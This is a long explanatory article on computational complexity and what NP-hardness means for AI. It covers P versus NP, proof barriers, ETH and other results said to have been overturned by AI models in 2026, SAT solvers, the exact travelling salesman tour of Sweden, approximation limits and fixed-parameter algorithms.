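| Decide whether a given round trip is the shortest | coNP-complete |
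| Count the round trips that fit the budget | #P-complete |

Anyone who applies a hardness result to an AI agent should state which version of the task the result covers and whether the agent has to solve that version. If a company wants its delivery agent to guarantee, on any map, that no shorter route exists, the result in the fifth row applies. If the company only wants a route that gets the vans home by six, that result is no reason to think the agent will fail.

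## Which hardness claims are proved, and which are assumed?

If P ≠ NP, no program can find the shortest delivery route on every map in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. Arguments about AI often state the conclusion without the condition. This became riskier in the autumn of 2026, when AI models refuted three standard assumptions of complexity theory in a single month and proved several old conjectures. The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

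| Claim | In words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ EXP | Some problems that exponential time can solve are beyond polynomial time | Proved, 1965 |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no quick method of solution | Open |
| P = BPP | Coin flips never turn a slow problem into a polynomial-time one | Open |
| L = BPL | Coin flips do not help a program that has very little memory | Proved, October 2026 |
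| VP ≠ VNP | Additions and multiplications alone cannot compute the permanent quickly | Proved, November 2026 |
| 3SUM and APSP hypotheses | The textbook methods for two everyday problems are essentially the fastest | Refuted, October 2026 |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT takes exponential time | Refuted, October 2026 |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Satisfiability takes nearly exponential time | Open |

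### More time solves more problems

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a computer given substantially more time can solve problems that it could not solve before. This result, the time hierarchy theorem, implies that P and EXP are different classes. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions.

A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another as its input. Let Contrary be a program that does the following when its input is a program M of length n.

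1. Run M on M's own text for at most 2ⁿ steps.
2. If M stops in that time and answers yes, answer no.
3. Otherwise answer yes.

Contrary takes about 2ⁿ steps plus the overhead of simulating M, so the problem it decides is in EXP. Suppose a polynomial-time program called Quick decides the same problem in at most n¹⁰ steps. 2ⁿ is larger than n¹⁰ whenever n is at least 59. If Quick's text is shorter than 59 symbols, we can pad it with comments, which don't affect how it runs. When we give Contrary this text, it runs Quick on the text, has time to reach Quick's answer, and gives the opposite one. The two programs therefore disagree on that input, so Quick does not decide the problem. The same argument works for any other polynomial, with a different number in place of 59.

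Theorists call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with every program listed down the side and every program's text along the top, Contrary reverses the answers on the diagonal.

The same method separates time limits that are much closer together. Some problems in P have algorithms that take about n¹⁰¹ steps but none that takes n¹⁰⁰. Theorists also use it to prove that unlimited chess on an n × n board needs exponential time. Every problem in EXP reduces to that game, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the game would put Contrary's problem in P.

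The method does not separate P from NP, at least not directly. To separate them, we would need a version of Contrary whose yes answers had certificates that a checker could verify in some fixed polynomial time, say n⁵. But a checker that stops after n⁵ steps has no obvious way to determine what a program does in n⁶ steps.

### P versus NP

Nobody had proved or refuted P ≠ NP by 5 December 2026, but most researchers expect it to be true. In polls of researchers by William Gasarch of the University of Maryland, the share who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among the experts in the 2019 poll, the share was 99%.

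That is good evidence of what specialists think, but they have been confidently wrong about a related question. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent for multiplying matrices was 2, before OpenAI showed in November that it is 9/4.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximate solutions, but not a proof of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this was "surely not for lack of trying". By late November, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far away. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that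 Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford also thinks the November results could bring a proof closer, but expects it to need new approaches.

A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has imagined. Many attempted proofs fail to do this. One article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* argued that satisfiability needs at least 2^(δn) steps for every δ below 1, which would imply P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all algorithms for the problem.

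Michael Sipser of MIT, who worked on P versus NP for years in the 1980s, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no road map" (*Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge*, 2023). However, theorists have proved that two broad families of methods cannot settle the question.

**Relativization.** The argument about Contrary still works if every program can consult the same oracle, a box that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step. Whenever M consults the oracle, Contrary does too and passes on the answer. A proof that survives this change "relativizes". In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay used two oracles to show that no such proof can settle P versus NP. The first oracle solves one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, so polynomial-time programs that consult it can solve everything in PSPACE. Certificates don't let them solve anything more, because a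 machine with polynomial memory could try every certificate and work out the oracle's answers itself. P therefore equals NP with this oracle, which rules out a relativizing proof of P ≠ NP. The second oracle answers yes to at most one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit questions for each n. If there is a yes, the question that produces it is a certificate, but a program without the certificate may have to try nearly all the questions. P and NP differ with this oracle, so no relativizing proof can show that they are equal.

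**Natural proofs.** Every polynomial-time program has equivalent circuits of polynomial size, as in the proof of Cook's theorem, so showing that some NP problem has no circuits that small would prove P ≠ NP. In the 1980s theorists proved similar results for restricted kinds of circuit, usually by finding a property that the hard function has and that no function with small circuits has. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof "natural" if a fair share of all functions have the property and a program can test for it quickly, given the function's full table of outputs. Such a test would distinguish the output tables of small circuits from random bits. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs), cryptographers can build small circuits whose output tables no efficient test can distinguish from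 random bits. In that case, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs more than polynomial-size circuits. Unlike the first barrier, this one depends on an unproved assumption.

### How weak the known lower bounds are

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem using less than a stated amount of a resource, such as time. Proved lower bounds are often far below what people believe to be true. One proved bound concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether n given numbers are all different. Sorting the numbers and comparing neighbours solves it in about n log n steps. In 1983 Michael Ben-Or proved that no program that handles the numbers only through arithmetic and comparisons can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

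Ben-Or's bound is superlinear, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but only barely. For a million numbers, it is about 20 million steps. A proof that a problem lies outside P would need a bound that eventually passes n², n³ and every higher power. Ben-Or's bound also doesn't apply to programs that can look at the numbers' digits. Such a program can usually find duplicates in about n steps by using the digits to sort the numbers into many small bins.

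General circuits can imitate any program, and proving bounds for them is harder still. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost every function of n bits needs roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. For n = 100 that is about 10²⁸ gates. But his argument doesn't identify any function that needs so many. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang set a new record for a specific, easily described function by proving that it needs at least about 3.1n gates, or 310 for n = 100.

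NEXP is the version of NP with exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. Aaronson (2026) lists as an open problem whether NEXP contains any problem that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve. The statement that it does is also missing from OpenAI's October release, which shows how much remains to be proved.

### VP ≠ VNP: a lower bound for arithmetic

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published a different one about six hours later. Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

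Leslie Valiant proposed the conjecture VP ≠ VNP in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. VP contains the families of polynomials that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits can compute, using only additions, multiplications and constants. VNP includes all of VP, and the permanent (the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus) is one of its hardest members. The conjecture therefore means that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit computes the permanent.

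Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved that a circuit computing the permanent of an n × n table needs at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) gates for some constant c, and that OpenAI proved a similar bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both hold in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

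These bounds grow faster than every polynomial, but slowly. If the constant c were 1, Anthropic's bound for a 100 × 100 table would be about 2,100 gates, fewer than the 10,000 numbers in the table. The best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) steps. The true requirement could be anywhere in between.

Anthropic acknowledges in its paper, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, that the theorem leaves P versus NP open. The new bounds apply to arithmetic circuits, which can only add and multiply. They don't cover ordinary programs that also read individual bits, compare numbers or choose what to do next.

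### L = BPL: memory and coin flips

OpenAI's October release also settled a question about memory. L is the class of decision problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to log n, not counting the input, which it can read but not change. That is enough to store a few counters and positions in the input. BPL adds coin flips to L, just as BPP adds them to P.

A maze shows why coins might help. Suppose a program must decide whether a route connects two rooms in a maze of n rooms, where n is a million. It can wander at random for about n³ steps, which is likely to take it through every room it can reach. It needs only about 20 bits to record the current room and 60 to count its steps. Without coins, it is much less clear how the program can avoid going round in circles, since it has no space to list the rooms it has visited. In the mid-2000s Omer Reingold found a way to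 solve the maze problem without coins in similarly little memory. L = BPL means that the same can be done for every problem that a program can solve with coins and this little memory.

The corresponding question about time, whether P = BPP, remains open. L = BPL does not settle how L compares with P or NP.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The refutations began on 5 October, a day before OpenAI's release, when Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams announced faster algorithms for two problems in P. They used a crucial idea from an Anthropic model.

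The first problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered these exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 respectively, although theorists had come to assume over the decades that no algorithm could lower either one.

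If we ignore constant factors, the new 3SUM method takes half as many steps as the old one when the list has 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers. For the same saving on shortest paths, the network would need 2²⁰⁰⁰ points. The new methods matter mainly because other results relied on the two assumptions. MIT's *6.890 Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2014), a course on hardness proofs, used 3SUM to argue that many problems in computational geometry need quadratic time, since a faster method for any of them would give a faster method for 3SUM.

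Those reductions are still correct, but they are no longer a reason to think the geometry problems need n² steps. They show only that each problem is at least as hard as 3SUM, so they don't supply faster algorithms for the geometry problems, any of which may still need n² steps.

Both 3SUM and APSP were in P all along, so the new algorithms leave P versus NP where it was.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

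Three weeks later, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was disproved. It held that the base of the exponential running time for 3-SAT could never go below some fixed number greater than 1. Trying every assignment of a formula with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, and researchers had spent decades finding algorithms with a lower base. Uwe Schöning reached about 1.334 in 1999, and the record before October 2026 was 1.307. At n = 100, that record reduces 10³⁰ steps to about 4 × 10¹¹.

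OpenAI's model found its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 16 October, and a Lean check followed the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October. The bound in OpenAI's Lean version still refutes ETH, though it is slightly weaker than the one in its paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes.

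The running time is roughly exp(n/√log n), ignoring constants and a log log n factor. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* explains where the square root comes from in Anthropic's version. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes, with a table at each node and shared bits between each pair of nodes. It then counts satisfying assignments by adding up products of table entries, merging groups of nodes level by level. Each extra level roughly squares K, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent of the running time by about √2. The exponent is therefore proportional to 1/√log K. Since K is at most a small power of n, this becomes 1/√log n.

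This progress is very slow. Halving the exponent per variable takes two more levels. Those levels raise K to about its fourth power, so the formula must grow from n variables to about n⁴.

### When does the new algorithm win?

Suppose the hidden constant in the new method's running time is 10, so that the method takes 2^(10n/√log₂ n) steps. The old method takes 1.307ⁿ steps, or about 2^(0.386n). The new method is faster only if 10/√log₂ n is less than 0.386, which requires log₂ n to be more than about 670. The formula would then need more than about 2⁶⁷⁰ variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

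The constant 10 is only an illustration, and the real figures are much worse. *Lowered crossover points* puts the crossover between Anthropic's algorithm as published and the best older method that uses no randomness at about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, a number with about 660 billion digits. This corresponds to a hidden constant of roughly 15,000 in the formula with the log log n factor. With improvements, the estimated crossover falls to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. OpenAI's main algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has more than about 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables.

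In an easier case, the formula has only as many clauses as variables and the task is to count the satisfying assignments. The algorithm as published starts to beat the older ones at 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, and the same paper lowers that crossover to about 2⁴²⁰. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody will ever write down a formula on which these versions of the algorithm beat the older ones.

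### What happens to results that relied on it?

Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show that other problems could not have fast algorithms. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said the refutation could make about 50 of his papers irrelevant or in need of another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Some conclusions turned out to be false. In the cluster editing problem, the task is to add or remove at most k lines so that a graph falls into separate groups, with a line between every two points in the same group. Cao and Chen conjectured that this problem has an algorithm whose running time is subexponential in k. Others then showed that no such algorithm exists if ETH is true, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proved that one does exist.

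Other conclusions have lost their support but have not been disproved. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems in which the chosen points of a graph must form one connected piece. A natural translation of such a problem into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new running time has an exponent larger than n, so the translation yields no subexponential algorithm, and it remains unknown whether these problems take exponential time.

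Many results still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where L is the length of the formula and ε is any fixed number above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it.

The travelling salesman problem on a flat map, with straight-line distances, shows how the repair works. A reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a map with about s² cities. An algorithm that could solve every map of n cities in 2^(n^0.4) steps would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.8) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. In the same way, this older hypothesis rules out any exponent of the form n^c with c below 0.5. ETH rules out every exponent that grows more slowly than √n, including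 some that the older hypothesis allows, such as √n/log n.

*Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an AFP interview published in The Standard, gives the reactions of ETH's best-known critic and the two researchers who proposed it. Ryan Williams of MIT, the critic, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated. Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH with Russell Impagliazzo, was surprised but did not think the research built around it would simply disappear. Impagliazzo was less cheerful and would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

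After the refutation, ETH can no longer support the claim that no AI system could solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but one can still argue, on the assumption that P ≠ NP, that no AI system could solve every instance in polynomial time.

We can't tell from either the refutation or the surviving conjecture how long a program will take on a particular formula. The refutation did not change the speed of the programs that solve 3-SAT formulas for chip designers and route planners. Impagliazzo expects it to have immediate consequences for almost no one.

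## Can a machine solve problems that are NP-hard?

Planning errands, packing a suitcase and seating guests at a wedding are all NP-hard in their general form. The online essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* concludes that "even superhuman intelligences will struggle with them". One of its examples is an afternoon with eight errands around town, where finding out whether a better route exists supposedly takes exponential time. There are only 20,160 round trips from home through eight stops, so a computer that checks a billion per second finishes in 20 microseconds.

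If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact answer to every instance of an NP-hard problem. This does not imply that no AI can do an NP-hard task, because the result is limited in three ways. It applies to the worst case, but most instances may be easy. It applies to exact answers, but an answer within 1% of the best may be easy to find. It applies to the general problem, but the version someone needs to solve may be an easier special case. Whether any of this helps depends on the problem, because for some problems even guaranteeing a roughly good answer is NP-hard.

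### How SAT solvers work

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. Chip designers use SAT solvers to check that two circuits always give the same output, and programmers use them to look for bugs. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) says that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses. A million variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments, a number with about 301,000 digits, so the solvers can't be trying them all.

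Most of a SAT solver's work is unit propagation. If every term in a clause but one is false, the last term must be true. Setting it may leave another clause with only one open term, and so on, so one guess can settle thousands of variables.

The other main technique is conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which lets a solver avoid repeating its mistakes. Take a formula that contains these three clauses among many others:

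(not-x or y) and (not-a or not-x or z) and (not-y or not-z)

Suppose the solver has set a to true, then assigned values to b and c, which don't occur in these clauses, and now sets x to true. The first clause forces y to be true, and the second forces z to be true because a and x both are. The third clause then fails, because it doesn't allow y and z to both be true. The solver traces the failure back to a and x, which can therefore never both be true, and adds the clause (not-a or not-x) to the formula. It then returns directly to the point where it set a, undoes its assignments to b and c, and sets x to false.

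Without the new clause, the solver could run into the same clash for every combination of values for the variables it chose after a and before x. With 20 such variables instead of two, that could happen about a million times.

Researchers don't fully understand why this works so well on industrial formulas. The usual explanation is that the formulas have hidden structure. A chip, for example, consists of modules with few connections between them, so a clause learned in one module stays useful whatever happens in the others.

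### Formulas that defeat them

Formulas without such structure can be hard even when they are small. A program can generate a random 3-SAT formula by repeatedly picking three variables and negating each with probability one half. Nearly all large random formulas are satisfiable below a threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable, and nearly none are above it. Formulas close to this threshold are the hardest for their size, and a CDCL solver can fail on one with only a few hundred variables.

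Part of the reason is that every clause a CDCL solver learns follows from earlier ones by resolution, a rule that combines (x or y) with (not-x or z) to give (y or z). In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that for almost all large random formulas above the threshold, any resolution proof that no satisfying assignment exists is exponentially long. A solver that reasons only by resolution must therefore take exponential time on these formulas.

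Pigeonhole formulas are much simpler to describe. One formula, for example, states that 21 pigeons sit in 20 holes with no two in the same hole. It has 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. It is easy to see that no assignment satisfies the formula, because there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact also grow exponentially, and a plain CDCL solver already cannot solve the 20-hole formula in practice.

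Haken's theorem limits one method of proof, and a program that recognises the problem can use another. Green and colleagues asked a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, using sample formulas from that family. One family was about placing rooks on a chessboard. The agent's solver for that family reconstructs the board from the clauses, then shows by counting that the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold.

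These specialist solvers cost $37 each on average. Green and colleagues tested them on formulas the agent had not seen and compared them, in each family, with the best of four recent competition winners. The specialists did better in 121 of the 189 families. Their average score, which combines speed with the number of formulas solved, was about five times better, even counting the time needed to check the answers. A general solver built from more than a hundred prototype specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

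The agent used only known algorithms. It chose ones that suited each family, which made its solvers less general. The worst failure was in a family where one test formula had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. None of the agent's samples from that family had been shuffled this way, and its solver scored 10,000 times worse than the general-purpose programs.

### The tour of Sweden

Researchers have exactly solved a large instance of the traveling salesman problem, covering 24,978 places in Sweden. The University of Waterloo's *SW24978*, a log of the computation, records the shortest tour known at each date and the best proved lower bound.

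| Date | Shortest known tour | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2001 | 855,683 | none yet |
| 26 August 2001 | 855,683 | 855,331 |
| 30 September 2001 | 855,610 | 855,331 |
| 18 March 2003 | 855,597 | 855,331 |
| 24 March 2003 | 855,597 | 855,493 |
| 2 June 2003 | 855,597 | 855,528 |
| 20 May 2004 | 855,597 | 855,597 |

The first tour took less than five and a half days to compute on one processor and was only 0.01% longer than the shortest possible tour. The work in the right-hand column took the 85 processor-years.

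To raise the lower bound, the researchers first made the problem easier by letting their program use fractions of roads. The fractions at each city had to add up to two, and no road could count more than once. A technique called linear programming quickly finds the shortest fractional solution. Every real tour also follows these rules, with each road counted fully or not at all, so no tour can be shorter than that solution.

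That bound is often too low. Take six cities in two distant groups of three, with roads of length 1 inside each group and length 10 between the groups. The shortest solution has a total length of 6, but it consists of two separate triangles, not a tour. The program then adds a cutting plane, which is a rule that every tour satisfies but this solution does not, such as "at least two roads must join the two groups". The shortest solution now has two long roads and four short ones, for a total length of 24. A tour of length 24 exists, so it must be the shortest tour.

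On the Swedish map, cutting planes alone raised the bound to 855,391. The program then split the problem into cases, for instance by whether the tour uses a particular road, and found a bound for each. It could discard any case whose bound ruled out a tour shorter than Helsgaun's. The University of Waterloo describes five runs, each starting with the useful cutting planes from the ones before. The last run split the problem into 167,263 cases and left none open. It finished in January 2004, using idle time on a cluster of 96 two-processor workstations at Georgia Tech. Checking the 14.8 million cutting planes took until May.

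Researchers have since solved larger instances. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a team computed the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes 178 days of nonstop walking. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* contrasts this with a claim in the Washington Post that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities.

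The newspaper's figure is about right for a program that tries every tour. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tours of 22 cities, which would take 800 years to check at a billion per second. But the best way to finish a half-completed tour depends only on which cities are left and where the salesman is now, so for each such situation a program needs to keep only the shortest route so far. An algorithm from 1962 uses this fact to solve any map of n cities in about n²·2ⁿ steps. For 22 cities that is two billion steps, or about two seconds at the same speed. For 100 cities it is about 10³⁴ steps, far too many to run.

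Cutting planes solve much larger maps, but they are not guaranteed to be fast. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed maps on which the method works badly. Concorde, the program that solved the Swedish map, needs several days for one of these maps with only 200 cities, over a million times longer than for an ordinary map of that size.

### Approximate answers

Most people who plan routes don't need proof that theirs is the shortest. One commenter on *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* pointed out that an AI model asked to pack a suitcase can pass the problem to an optimisation program, and that nobody minds if the result is slightly imperfect. The shortest known tour of 1.9 million places around the world is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*.

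That percentage applies to one map, but theorists want guarantees for every map, which they measure by the approximation ratio. An algorithm has ratio 1.5 for the travelling salesman problem if its tour is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. When the goal is to maximize something, the ratio is below 1, and an algorithm with ratio 0.9 always achieves at least 90% of the maximum.

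Nautilus' *One-Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* mentions that a polynomial-time algorithm has long existed for finding a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest when distances are the same in both directions. The algorithm also requires that a detour through a third city never shortens a trip. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed in the 1990s that for any chosen percentage above zero, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a tour within that percentage of the shortest, even though finding the shortest one is still NP-hard.

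Arora's method divides the map into four squares, divides each of those into four, and so on. It considers only tours that cross the edge of a square at a few evenly spaced points. This makes the tour slightly longer, but it lets the program solve the smallest squares first and combine the results. In one version, the running time for n cities and an error of ε is about n·(log n)^(c/ε), for some constant c. If c were 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% on the Swedish map would take more than 10¹¹⁶ steps. Later versions are faster. The practical programs that find tours like Helsgaun's have no such guarantee, but their error is usually below 1%.

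### Why 7/8 is the limit for 3-SAT

MAX-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. If each clause has three different variables, choosing every value by coin flip satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight settings of three variables makes a clause false. A simple algorithm guarantees 7/8 without randomness. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even on formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause.

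Cook's theorem is not enough to prove this. When the answer to a problem is no, the formula that Cook's method produces may have an assignment that breaks only one clause in a million. An algorithm that satisfies 99.9% of the clauses could not distinguish that formula from a satisfiable one. Håstad needed a reduction that turns every problem whose answer is no into a formula where every assignment breaks many clauses.

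The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992 makes such reductions possible. It shows that certificates for any problem in NP can be written in a redundant form that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the certificate is. A correct certificate always passes, but if the answer to the instance is no, every supposed certificate fails at least half the time. The redundancy spreads any error across the whole certificate, so the checker is likely to find it.

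In Håstad's version, the checker reads only three bits of the certificate and tests whether the number of 1s is odd, or in some cases even. Some certificate passes almost every test if the answer is yes, but no certificate passes much more than half if the answer is no.

These tests translate directly into clauses. Four of the eight settings of three bits fail the test, so four clauses express it, each ruling out one bad setting. A failed test breaks exactly one of its four clauses. If half the tests fail, then one clause in eight is false, and 7/8 are true. An algorithm that could guarantee noticeably more than 7/8 would therefore distinguish yes from no for every problem in NP. (Håstad needed a more complicated test for formulas that are completely satisfiable.)

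Unless P = NP, no AI system can use a polynomial-time algorithm that always satisfies 87.6% of the clauses, even when all of them can be satisfied. But this is a worst-case result, and SAT solvers regularly satisfy every clause of large industrial formulas.

For some problems, no useful approximation is possible in the worst case. One is independent set, the problem of inviting as many guests as possible without including two who dislike each other. For any small ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs of n points that have an independent set of n^(1−ε) points from graphs where the largest has only n^ε. With a million guests and ε = 0.1, this means distinguishing a guest list that allows a party of about 250,000 from one that allows a party of only about 4.

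### Max-Cut and the Unique Games Conjecture

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point to a group at random puts half the lines between the groups on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves, on average, at least about 87.8% of the maximum possible number.

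Their algorithm gives each point an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions and turns the arrows so that those of joined points are as far apart as possible. A technique called semidefinite programming does this efficiently. The algorithm then cuts the space in half at random through the centre and groups the points by which side their arrows fall on.

If the arrows of two joined points are at an angle θ, the slice separates them with probability θ/180°. The line joining them contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total that the first step maximises, a total at least as large as the best cut. The ratio of the probability to the contribution is lowest when θ is about 134°, where it is 0.742/0.845, or about 0.878. The algorithm therefore cuts at least 87.8% as many lines as the best cut, on average.

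This ratio is the true limit, though it looks like an accident of the method. Subhash Khot and three colleagues proved in the 2000s that a better ratio is NP-hard to achieve if the Unique Games Conjecture holds, as *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) recounts. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026. Until then, the best result that didn't rely on it ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941.

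Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Aaronson (2026) gives a version of it in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* about equations of the form x − y = b, where the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number p, like hours on a clock. Under the conjecture, even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies 1% of them.

The word "unique" means that once x has a value, the equation allows only one value for y. This makes the problem easy if all the equations can hold together, because an algorithm can choose a value for one variable, use the equations to work out every variable connected to it, and try the next value if it finds a contradiction. The method fails when 1% of the equations are false, because one false equation early on can make every later value wrong.

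Many researchers doubted the conjecture. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), Khot, Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and others got halfway to a proof that year. They showed that the problem is NP-hard when about half of the equations can hold, instead of 99%. This persuaded Boaz Barak of Harvard, who had been one of the best-known doubters.

The 2026 proof is a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT. It turns a satisfiable formula into a system in which nearly all the equations can hold, and an unsatisfiable one into a system in which almost none can. As in the PCP theorem, this requires a redundant code for certificates and a random test. Each equation has two variables, so the test can compare only two places in the certificate. It adds noise, a small random change, to the position it reads and checks that the answer changes only as expected.

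The noise has to leave correct certificates almost unaffected while exposing false ones, and earlier codes could not do both well enough. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes the new code, which uses a non-linear rule built from quadratic formulas. The noise rarely changes the rule's output, but it affects any sufficiently rich family of linear functions with probability at least 1/8. The proof can therefore finish with an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra. Moshkovitz calls the construction "Hadamard with a noise test", after a classical linear code. The Lean version has 475 files and includes a new proof of the PCP theorem.

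The reduction is polynomial, but its exponent is enormous. According to Xie, the exponent grows like a tower of powers as the permitted fraction of false equations shrinks. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of how long it takes to solve any system small enough to write down. The theorem is also consistent with a known subexponential-time algorithm for unique games.

In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra proved that the conjecture has consequences for many problems besides Max-Cut. If it is true, one method based on semidefinite programming gives the best possible ratio for every problem in which the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of a fixed kind as possible. Designing algorithms for a range of problems would then need no ingenuity, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018). Greater intelligence could not produce a polynomial-time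 algorithm with a better worst-case ratio for those problems unless P = NP.

Restricting the input helps even here. If each point has at most d lines, Buhai and colleagues can beat 0.878 by roughly 1/d. Their algorithm shifts each point slightly, based on its neighbours' positions, before the final step. They developed the analysis in a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better on such graphs unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

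### Special cases and small parameters

A hardness proof for the general problem may not apply to the instances someone needs to solve. Sudoku is NP-complete only if the grid can be any size. The newspaper version always has a 9 × 9 grid, so it has a finite number of instances, and a computer can solve each in a fraction of a second.

Structure can also make a problem easy at every size. Suppose a company wants to invite as many employees as possible to a party, but nobody will come if their direct manager does. This is independent set on an organisation chart, which branches but has no loops. A program can work up from the bottom of the chart, calculating the largest possible guest list from each person and everyone below them, once for if that person comes and once for if they don't. For a manager whose three staff manage nobody, the two numbers are 1 and 3. Each person's numbers follow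 from those of their direct reports, so one pass through the chart is enough, even with 100,000 employees.

A problem may also be easy when some quantity in it is small. Suppose a host has 1,000 possible guests and wants to leave out at most 20 so that no two of the rest dislike each other. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 people. If two guests dislike each other, at least one of them must be left out. A program can therefore pick any such pair, try leaving out each of the two in turn, then repeat with the guests who remain. After 20 rounds it has at most 2²⁰ cases, about a million. If 20 exclusions are enough, there can be at most about 20,000 hostile pairs, so even scanning the full list of pairs in every case takes about 20 billion steps, or 20 seconds at a billion steps per second.

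Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time at most f(k) times a fixed power of n, where k is the small quantity, or parameter, and f can be any function. Here f(k) is 2^k, so the exponential growth depends on the number of exclusions, not the number of guests. The choice of parameter matters. If the host wants to invite k people rather than exclude k, a hostile pair no longer gives a two-way choice, because both might stay at home. Standard methods then take time that grows like n raised to a multiple of k.

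### Protein folding

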